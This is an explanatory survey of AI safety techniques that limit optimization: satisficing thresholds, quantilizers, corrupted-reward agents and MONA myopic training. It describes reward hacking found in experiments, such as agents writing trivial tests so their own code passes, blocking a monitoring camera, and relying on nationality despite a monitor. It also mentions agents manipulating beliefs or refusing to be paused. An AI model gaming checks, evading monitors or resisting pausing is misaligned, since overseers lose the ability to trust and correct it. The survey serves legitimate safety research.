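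### Agents that have to learn

All of this assumes an accurate model. The agents in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* had none and learned the value of each action by trial and error. They showed promise in repeated choices between slot machines but fell short in more complex settings. A maximizer only needs to know which action is best, whereas an aspiration-based agent needs accurate values. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 10, but the agent believes they are worth 3 and 4. A maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 7 thinks the target is out of reach, so it also takes the higher-valued action and gets 10. Something like this happened in the slot-machine tests, where agents that underestimated their options began by maximizing, overshot their targets and later learned to avoid rewards. It is a awkward flaw in a safety method if underestimating what is possible turns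 the agent into a maximizer, though Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which learning did look workable for a single quantity.

Later related work gives agents an objective again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes agents that pursue a measure of human power without strictly maximizing it. It argues from simple scenarios and a gridworld experiment that such agents might be safer than reward maximizers. It also lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out conditions for such a measure. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score. But flaws in the measure matter again once an agent pursues it.

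### Thresholds in language models

SatisfIA builds the target into the agent's decision procedure, which is more reliable than telling a language model to hold a target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on tasks with biological and economic themes and found behaviour resembling that of a runaway optimizer. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* describes how, over long runs, models occasionally start to maximize a single quantity without limit, even when the task has a target value and too much is undesirable.

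*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces a method called SITAlign, which enforces thresholds while a model writes its answer and needs no retraining. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to clear a bar. For each next word or word fragment, it looks for the probabilities π that maximize

E[helpfulness] − β × KL(π‖π₀), subject to E[harmlessness] ≥ threshold

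where π₀ is the original model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The solution multiplies each original probability by exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)/β). The weight λ is zero if the answer would clear the threshold anyway, and rises as the threshold becomes harder to meet. SITAlign estimates λ with a quick approximation, because an exact calculation would take too long.

To see whether a threshold made sense, the researchers scored answers from a small model, Zephyr-7B, using a harmlessness reward model with a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers then ran three experiments, pairing helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers with a baseline model's, and the threshold was the level at which answers won or tied half the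 time on the second quality in each pair.

In all three experiments, SITAlign scored higher on the main quality than a leading method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. The gain in helpfulness was 22.3% when harmlessness was the constraint and about 10% when humour was. The weighted-sum method did better on the second quality, as expected of a method that keeps trying to increase it. In one example, a user asked what tools they would need to dismember a body. Both answers refused, but only SITAlign's suggested a funeral director for lawful ways to deal with human remains. Raising the harmlessness threshold made answers less helpful and, at first, slightly more harmless, but the gain in harmlessness then levelled off.

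These results support using thresholds to balance two qualities, but they provide little evidence about reward hacking. The paper leaves to future research whether satisficing reduces over-optimization of reward models. It might do so for harmlessness, because SITAlign stops pushing that score up once it is high enough. But SITAlign still maximizes the helpfulness score, and only the KL penalty restrains it from finding answers that the helpfulness model overrates. The threshold also applies to an average, so it can be met even when one possible answer is terrible. For example, if nine possible answers score −8 and a tenth scores −36, the average is −10.8, which meets a threshold of −12.

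### Satisfying the model

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies the idea of "enough" to preferences that developers never meant a model to have, such as wanting high grades. It compares them to hunger, which is harmless in people who can eat without stealing. Developers would find a reward that the model values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would give it that reward for every task unless they caught it undermining them. A model that no longer had to seek high grades might do more honest work on tasks that people can't easily check.

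Redwood Research warns that such a model might also try less hard, and that satisfying its easily met preferences could leave more ambitious ones in control of its behavior. The biggest current obstacle is identifying a model's preferences. In an informal trial, Claude 4.6 Opus mostly denied having such preferences, though in one run it chose a $50 donation to charity.

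## The case for choosing at random among good actions

A satisficer may carry out any plan that clears its threshold, so it can still end up with the most extreme one. Jessica Taylor's answer is to make an agent unlikely to do anything that people would rarely do. Her design, which she presented at a 2016 workshop and which MIRI summarized, is the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of actions such as what people usually do in the same situation, and picks at random from the part of it that scores best:

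1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by the proxy objective.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last one would overshoot, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept for each.

Suppose a trading agent's base distribution describes what human traders do on a given day, and one trader in 10,000 tries something that crashes the market. The table shows the chance that the agent picks each plan at different values of q.

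| Plan | Profit | q = 1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market | $20,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Exploit price gaps between exchanges | $5,000 | 9.99% | 49.95% | 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Research and pick stocks | $2,000 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | $1,000 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected profit | | $1,702 | $3,508 | $5,015 | $5,150 | $20,000 |

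With q = 1, the agent copies the traders. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer, which would crash the market every time. In this example, going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 nearly triples the expected profit, while going from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only $135 and makes a crash ten times as likely.

### The guarantee

The kept probabilities add up to q, so the agent has to divide them by q to make them add up to 1. If D(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, it follows that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy objective leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

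Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If a crash does $1 million of damage to other people, the human traders have an expected hidden cost of $100 a day. The agent's is at most $1,000 a day with q = 0.1 and $10,000 with q = 0.01. The designers can rely on this bound without knowing which action carries the hidden cost or having thought of a market crash.

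The bound requires costs that are never negative. Suppose half the actions in a base distribution do $10 of hidden harm and the other half do $10 of hidden good. The average cost is zero, so the bound, which is 1/q times the average cost, is also zero. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and does $10 of harm each time.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy under certain assumptions. The proof assumes that the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most k. It also assumes that they want a limit on expected cost that holds for every cost function consistent with this knowledge. Among strategies that respect the limit, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

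If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as it is in the base distribution, and all of the hidden cost belongs to that action, the strategy's expected cost is t × k. Any action might be the costly one, so the designers have to cap t for every action. The highest-scoring strategy under that cap is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, which gives the top action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next action, until no probability is left.

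Under Taylor's assumptions, dropping the very top of the ranking as well, for example by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, lowers the score without making the agent safer. The strangest tricks are probably at the top, but under these assumptions the hidden harm could equally well lie in the band that remains. Dropping the top can be worthwhile if the designers know that the proxy gets less reliable towards the top.

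Other ways of mixing imitation and optimization lack the cap. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, any exact action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit. Adding a KL penalty to a randomizing agent partly fixes this, but the guarantee is weaker because KL divergence averages the logarithm of Q(a)/D(a) and doesn't cap the largest ratio.

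### Repeated decisions

The guarantee covers a single choice, and an agent that quantilizes repeatedly can lose it completely. Suppose that human traders make a very large sale in 10% of hours, independently each hour. One such sale is harmless, but ten in a row crash the market. The probability that human traders make large sales in all of ten given hours is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If large sales score highest on the proxy, they fill the whole of the top 10%, so an agent with q = 0.1 makes one every hour and is certain to crash the market. Each large sale is only ten times as likely as it is among human traders, but over ten choices those factors multiply to 10¹⁰.

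The fix is to treat the whole ten-hour plan as one action. The agent ranks complete plans, keeps the top 10% and picks one at random, so the probability of a run of ten large sales rises at most tenfold, to one in a billion.

This greatly reduces performance. If the scores for different hours are independent and follow a bell curve, choosing from the top 10% of actions each hour gains about 17.5 hourly standard deviations over ten hours, because the top 10% of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from the top 10% of whole plans gains only about 5.5, because luck partly cancels out over a plan and the standard deviation of the total is only √10 times that of one hour. This gap widens for longer tasks. An agent could choose hour by hour with the same guarantee as for whole plans if it kept the top 79.4% each time, since 0.794¹⁰ is about 0.1, but it would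 gain only about 3.6. There are also far too many whole plans to list, since ten options an hour already allow ten billion plans over ten hours.

If each hour's hidden harm depends only on what the agent does in that hour, the harms add up and the factors don't multiply, so ten choices with q = 0.1 do at most ten times as much expected harm as ten human choices. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) builds on this case. It covers tasks with a finite number of situations, where one choice can affect which situation comes next, and represents the hidden harm as an unknown penalty on the reward. Kosoy shows that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current situation. She also gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the task, and concludes that quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the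 penalty can depend only on the current situation and choice, so it can't represent ten sales that are harmless separately and ruinous together unless the description of the situation includes the recent sales.

### Hidden benefits

Carey considers a proxy that can leave out good effects as well as bad ones. He writes an agent's true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the performance of human demonstrations by no more than k on average. The idea is that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions should still follow it when demonstrating the task.

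If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by another c × (1 − q)/q, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations may have offset hidden harm. With q = 0.1 and c = $100, this lowers the guarantee by $900.

The best strategy depends on which side has a limit:

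| Hidden benefits | Hidden harm | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Unlimited | Quantilize |
| Unlimited | Limited | Maximize or copy the demonstrations, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Copy the demonstrations |

If no trade could do more than $10,000 of hidden harm, for example, a maximizer that earns $20,000 is sure to net at least $10,000, and a quantilizer gives up profit it could have safely earned. With no limit on either side, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad.

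An agent with a narrow job may well fit the top row. An agent that acts freely in the world seems less likely to fit, because even ordinary actions can have large effects, good or bad, years later. Carey's result for that case leaves imitation as the only option.

### Tests in simulated games

Carey tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In the first, a car in a valley should reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible, but its proxy reward is how far to the right it is at each moment. In the second, a hopping robot should stay up and move forward, but its proxy is how far it leans forward on average. The third is a pinball game where the proxy is the ordinary score, but the designer doesn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely.

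People produced the demonstrations by playing 901 runs for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. Carey ranked whole runs by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. He compared these agents with one that imitated every run and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent through trial and error to get more reward.

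The reinforcement learners all exploited the proxy. The car sat on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in all three tasks. The hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the plain imitator, but larger values of q made little difference, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

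This is awkward for the theory, because pinball is the only task where the guarantee applies, as its hidden part is a penalty and can never be positive. Carey points out that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas his agents had only a sample of human play and an approximate copy of it. A shortage of examples may have contributed. The top 1% of 3,835 hopper runs is 38 runs, but the top 1% of the pinball games is only about four. The experiments are good evidence that a quantilizer avoids a maximizer's worst mistakes, but imitation avoids them too, and there was only one clear case where the quantilizer's results justified its extra complexity.

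### When the reward signal is corrupt

A proxy can also go wrong because the signal that carries it breaks. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot discovering that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. From the readings alone, the robot can't tell whether the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes is wrong. They prove that if any reward might be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst agent's.

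Quantilizing helps if corrupt states are assumed to be few and good states plentiful. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ on a scale from 0 to 1, picks one at random and stays there. This version uses no human demonstrations. Its base distribution gives every state equal probability, and a reward threshold replaces the fixed fraction.

Suppose that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have a true reward of δ or more. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states meet it, so an agent choosing among them at random has at most a 0.1/3.2, or about 3%, chance of picking a corrupt one. If it picks an uncorrupted state, it gets a reward of at least 0.968. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same conditions,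 an ordinary reward maximizer can lose nearly all the available reward.

Choosing at random works because corrupt readings tend to be unusually high, and a maximizer seeks out the highest readings. Everitt and colleagues note that it would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered by chance.

The agent's safety also depends on what it randomizes over. Suppose a building has 100 doors. One leads to a room with an honest reward of 0.99, and the other 99 all lead to the faulty shower. Picking a door at random puts the robot in the shower 99% of the time, but picking a room at random does so only half the time. Common ways of adding randomness to reinforcement learning choose among individual actions, which here are the doors. Even choosing among whole plans can fail if most of the high-scoring plans are different routes to the same shower. The general version of the agent therefore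 chooses among plans that get their rewards in different places. Everitt and colleagues present it as a theoretical construction, since it would have to evaluate every possible plan.

They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with a softmax version that usually picks high-valued actions but sometimes others. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

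| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did far better in most cases, though its results varied widely between runs, as one would expect from an agent that picks a tile at random and stays on it. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, which was the best choice with four good tiles and the worst with one. With one good tile, the agent scored 0.05, although choosing between the good tile and the corrupt one with equal probability would give 0.45. Having only one good tile also clearly violates the assumption that good states are plentiful.

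Some real cases look more favourable. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It scored only about 20% higher than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose from many ways to win.

### Quantilizing a language model

The reference page *Quantilization* on the online forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a quantilizer is fairly easy to approximate with a language model, which already provides a distribution to draw from. To approximate q = 0.01, a developer can draw 1,000 answers, score them all, and pick one of the best ten at random.

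The guarantee still holds with this shortcut. If a disastrous answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of disastrous answers among the 1,000 is 0.1. Even if they all reach the top ten, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, so the risk is at most 1%.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It can only output an answer it has drawn, so its chance of giving a particular answer is at most n times the model's. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01%, best-of-100 gives it at most 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, which picks at random from the top 1% of the model's answers, has the same bound but a better average score, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies. Its answer is on average at the 99.5th percentile of the model's answers, compared with the 99th for best-of-100.

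The bound of n holds for any rule that outputs one of n draws, and several recent papers look for a better rule than taking the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. A setting λ controls how strongly the choice favors them. At λ = 0 the method reproduces the original model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

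The experiments used one reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. A small language model, Pythia 1.4B, had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, the true reward under ordinary best-of-n peaked at some value of n and fell when more answers were drawn. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the decline. If the proxy is always at odds with the true reward, the best λ is zero, and the developer should use the model's answers without selecting among them by proxy reward. But choosing λ well requires some information about the true reward, which the experimenters had and a developer may not.

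The same problem occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too optimistic. The paper then tests soft selection among 75 candidates as a possible remedy.

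*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a system that still picks the highest-scoring answer, but only after subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers it is uncertain about. The experiments trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then applied it to other mathematics problems and to unrelated reasoning tasks. The penalty resembles discounting the least reliable estimates most, and it uses information that a quantilizer ignores about which scores deserve less trust. However, it gives no protection against an answer that looks familiar but has a hidden harm, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee covers that case as long as such answers are rare.

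These methods are related to the quantilizer, and sampling takes more computation as q shrinks. With a q of one in a million, each answer takes at least a million draws. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer directly would avoid this, but in a discussion published by the research group Forethought, a researcher behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to do this is an open problem. A trained model would also only approximate the right probabilities, as Carey's did, and a small error in the probability of a very rare action can break the cap.

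### How to choose q

A quantilizer often picks mediocre actions if q is too large and picks only tricks if q is too small. If every high-scoring action is a trick, no value of q helps, and the designers need a different proxy.

One proposal is to derive q from the quality of the proxy. The designers measure how far the proxy overrates ordinary actions on average, which gives them k. They then choose the q with the highest guaranteed performance, which is the expected proxy score minus k/q. In the trading example, a $1 million crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives k = $100. The guarantee is $1,602 for q = 1, $3,008 for q = 0.2, $4,015 for q = 0.1 and −$4,850 for q = 0.01, so 0.1 is the best of these. If a crash did $10 million of damage, k would be $1,000 and the best choice would be q = 1, which is to copy the traders. A more accurate proxy thus permits more optimization. (If the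 designers know about the proxy's errors in some other form, the best strategy isn't always a quantilizer, and may leave out the top of the ranking where the estimates are too noisy.)

This is much better than picking a number that feels cautious, but k is hard to measure when the harm is rare. If the designers check 1,000 of the traders' actions, there is a 90% chance that they see no crash. If they see none, they can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%. At $1 million a crash, k could then be as high as $3,000, and they couldn't justify any q below 1. Decades of records would narrow this down a great deal for a long-established task such as trading shares, but there are no such records for a new kind of task.

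The designers could also keep every action that scores within some distance of the best, as Everitt and colleagues do. An agent with this rule never has to settle for mediocre actions. But if a few tricks score far above everything else, the agent will keep only those, however rare they are, and the guarantee of 1/q no longer holds.

### Where a trusted base comes from

MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends strongly on its base distribution. Its example is a system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. A base distribution modeled on what medical researchers do would make this action very improbable, so the quantilizer would be unlikely to take it even if the flawed objective gave it a high score.

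However, nobody has a complete list of what medical researchers might do, so in practice the base distribution would be a model that imitates them, and it may misjudge how often they take rare actions. Suppose people would crash the market once in 10,000 days, but the model would do so once in 100. An agent with q = 0.01 may then crash it every time. Language models have learned from thrillers and crime reports as well as from accounts of ordinary work, so we can't assume they will underestimate how often people take dramatic actions.

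If the base distribution reflects what people do, a system can't fill the top of the ranking by listing thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. If people crash the market one time in 10,000, all the ways of crashing it share that probability, however finely anyone divides them. The trick would work if the base distribution gave every plan on the list equal weight, as in the problem of the 99 doors.

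Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For very risky tasks, the safety bound is too weak to be useful. If 5% of ordinary attempts at a task end in disaster, the bound on a quantilizer's chance of disaster at q = 0.1 is 50%.

### Good outcomes forgone

The cap limits brilliant ideas as much as terrible ones. If a medical team would hit on a particular cure once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Very roughly, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 performs like the best of a thousand people. That is extremely useful, but far less than people hope for from a system much more intelligent than they are.

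Defenders can reply, with some justification, that an agent working at the level of the best person in a thousand, at great speed and in many copies, would still get a lot done. But more copies make more decisions, which adds risk. A hundred independent tasks with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Taylor also suggests getting more benefit for the same risk by requiring a low impact only within a specified domain and allowing large effects elsewhere. The designers would then have to know which domain the danger is in, and the original guarantee was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

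### The argument from limited output

A more theoretical objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer that can output only a few bits. Suppose a fixed random procedure generates a numbered list of 1,024 plans from the base distribution, and a maximizer can output only the number of one plan. That takes ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The maximizer will pick the best of the 1,024 plans, which is about as good as the plan a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 would choose. In general, a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer with log₂(1/q) bits of output. For q = 0.01, that is fewer than seven bits.

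The argument can also be used against quantilizers. Suppose the base distribution covers all possible strategies and favours those with short descriptions, so that any strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up roughly a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of it. A quantilizer with q a little smaller than 2⁻ⁿ must then do at least as well as the best of these n-bit strategies. One of them might be to walk to a computer and type in a short program that does the rest. On this view, if it is unsafe to let a powerful maximizer send even a short message, this quantilizer is unsafe too.

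The equivalence seems right, but how dangerous ten bits are depends on what they select. Choosing from 1,024 plans that human traders might have made, when one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, carries a risk of at most about 10%, however clever the chooser is. Choosing from 1,024 arbitrary computer programs has no such limit. The second half of the argument needs a base distribution in which a dangerous short program is about as common as its length suggests, and people going about their work don't type in programs at random. It is a strong objection to quantilizing over all possible strategies and a weak one to quantilizing over human behaviour. It also makes clear that a small output protects nobody if the list of options is itself dangerous. (Whether a quantilizer would seek power, or would keep its own q if it could change it, is a separate problem.)

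## The case for short planning horizons

A quantilizer that decides hour by hour can make a series of individually harmless sales that together crash a market. Other researchers try to prevent multi-step harm by limiting an agent's planning horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards influence its choices. They train the agent so that it gains nothing from setting up a later payoff.

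Suppose a trading agent pays $1,000 for a bet that the market will crash. It then causes the crash by making ten large sales at a loss of $500 each, and collects $20,000 the next day. It ends up $14,000 ahead, although every step before the payout loses money. If training counted only the immediate result of each action, the agent would have no reason to place the bet or make the sales. But if each large sale made a profit by itself, a short horizon wouldn't help, because the agent would make the sales anyway.

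### How later reward reaches earlier actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for its own reward and for all the reward that comes after it:

credit = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + ...

In this formula, r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, the bet in the example gets a credit of −$1,000 − $5,000 + $20,000 = $14,000 and the first sale gets $15,000, so training reinforces both. With γ = 0, the bet gets −$1,000 and each sale gets −$500, so training discourages them. This is myopic training, in which only immediate or near-term reward reinforces an action.

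Developers of language-model agents often rely heavily on this backward flow of reward. In the tasks that *EPO* (2025) covers, the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0 only on the final turn, and all its turns share that reward. An early turn that made a later cheat possible therefore gets as much credit as one that helped do the job properly.

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward but none is sufficient alone. They expect it to be harder to detect than a one-step cheat, partly because an agent can use its early steps to undermine the evaluation of later ones.

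### Approval in place of long-range planning

An agent that learned only from immediate reward would be useless for many tasks. It would have no reason to do research for a report, for example, if the only reward were for the finished report. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, solves this with an overseer, who can be a person or another AI system. The overseer estimates how much each action will help with the rest of the task, and the agent gets that estimate as part of its immediate reward. In situation s, training favours the action a that maximizes

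r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the ordinary immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Rewards from later steps don't enter the sum. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. An overseer who saw no good reason for ten loss-making sales wouldn't approve of them, even if it had never occurred to her that they might cause a crash.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what a MONA agent has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next one, and from each state to its reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has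 an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent's paths end at the immediate reward and the approval for its current action, so it has an incentive to control those two and the state they depend on, but nothing later.

The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is, but it gains nothing by making later approval easier to get.

A MONA agent can also outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval for an action equals the reward a human expert would get by taking over afterwards, the agent gets at least as much reward on average as the expert. For example, suppose the expert usually opens with a step that leads to success 60% of the time, but would succeed 80% of the time after a different step. The agent takes the different step, while an agent that only imitated her would usually take the first one.

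### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether they credited earlier steps with later reward.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score was mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

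After about 500 training steps, the agents with ordinary training were cheating regularly. On a problem about sorting a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. These agents scored high on their own tests but did badly on thorough tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests and higher on the thorough ones. Their training didn't reward writing thorough tests either, but it gave them no reason to write worse ones. Both kinds of agent tried the cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

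In the second setting, the same model summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Across five seeds, agents with ordinary training based their decisions on nationality despite the monitor, while MONA agents did about as well as possible without using nationality.

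The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simulated 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent got 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. But an agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended behaviour takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25, they score 0.90 and 1.75.

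Ordinary training again led to the cheat, and MONA didn't. The team also ran a version with neural networks, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the figures from their published data:

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The team then started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, since a failure to discover the cheat can't explain why the agent stopped.

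Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected them to collude under ordinary training and compete honestly under MONA. The agents with ordinary training tried colluding but settled on competing, and the MONA agents also competed.

The approval in the camera grid was also unrealistically good. The researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the overseer knew the right answer in advance. The coding experiment is more convincing in this respect because its overseer couldn't tell good tests from trivial ones.

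### How far ahead to look

Designers can set a horizon between one step and the whole task, so that an agent counts real rewards for the next few steps and relies on approval for anything further away. In the camera grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied both this horizon and the amount of random error in the approval.

When approval was accurate, the agent needed a horizon of only one step to do the task properly. As approval became noisier, agents with very short horizons increasingly failed at the task. Agents with medium horizons did the task as intended, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. Even with very noisy approval, there was some horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

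This middle range exists because the cheat takes more steps than the honest solution. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. If the shortest cheat took fewer steps than the honest solution, there might be no horizon that was both safe and long enough to be useful. Designers of real systems won't know how long the shortest cheat is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

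A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two three-step paths, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, 0 and 90 on one path and 0, 9 and −100 on the other. The first agent compares 1 with 0 and happens to pick the good path, while the second compares two-step totals of 1 and 9 and picks the bad one. A short-horizon agent might similarly set up a long cheat by accident, because the early steps happened to look good for other reasons, and then exploit it. The researchers think this is much less likely than finding the cheat by deliberate planning, but the possibility prevents them from proving that a short horizon rules out long cheats.

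### Approval that depends on results

The theorem assumes that later events can't affect the approval for the current action. Designers have a reason to break this assumption, because an overseer who can see how things turned out will usually judge better. Farquhar and colleagues tested a mild violation in the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the fixed model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

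They rank six ways of deciding on approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approval | Cheats that training could still reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Only steps that she thinks would help her own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Only steps that look useful to her |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Cheats that the forecasters foresee but don't report as cheats |
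| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | Cheats that the agent can steer her into completing unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any cheat that works in the simulation |
| The overseer waits for the real result | Any cheat, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be best in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have carried out.

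Much current research goes in the opposite direction. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a single reward at the end becomes less helpful as tasks get longer, because it is hard to tell which steps led to it. Several recent methods therefore work backward from the outcome to produce a signal for each step. This makes learning easier, but MONA excludes this kind of feedback.

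Some developers keep later rewards but change how they are combined. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research on models that receive a score for each step of their reasoning. The researchers identified adding up the later scores as a primary cause of reward hacking, and substantially reduced it by using the lowest later score instead. For example, a chain of reasoning that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 beats one that scores 0.6 at every step if the scores are added, but loses if only the lowest counts. However, this wouldn't stop an agent from cheating by writing trivial tests for its own code. Suppose writing thorough tests and writing trivial ones both score 1, and the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. The lowest score is higher with trivial tests, so the agent still gains by writing them.

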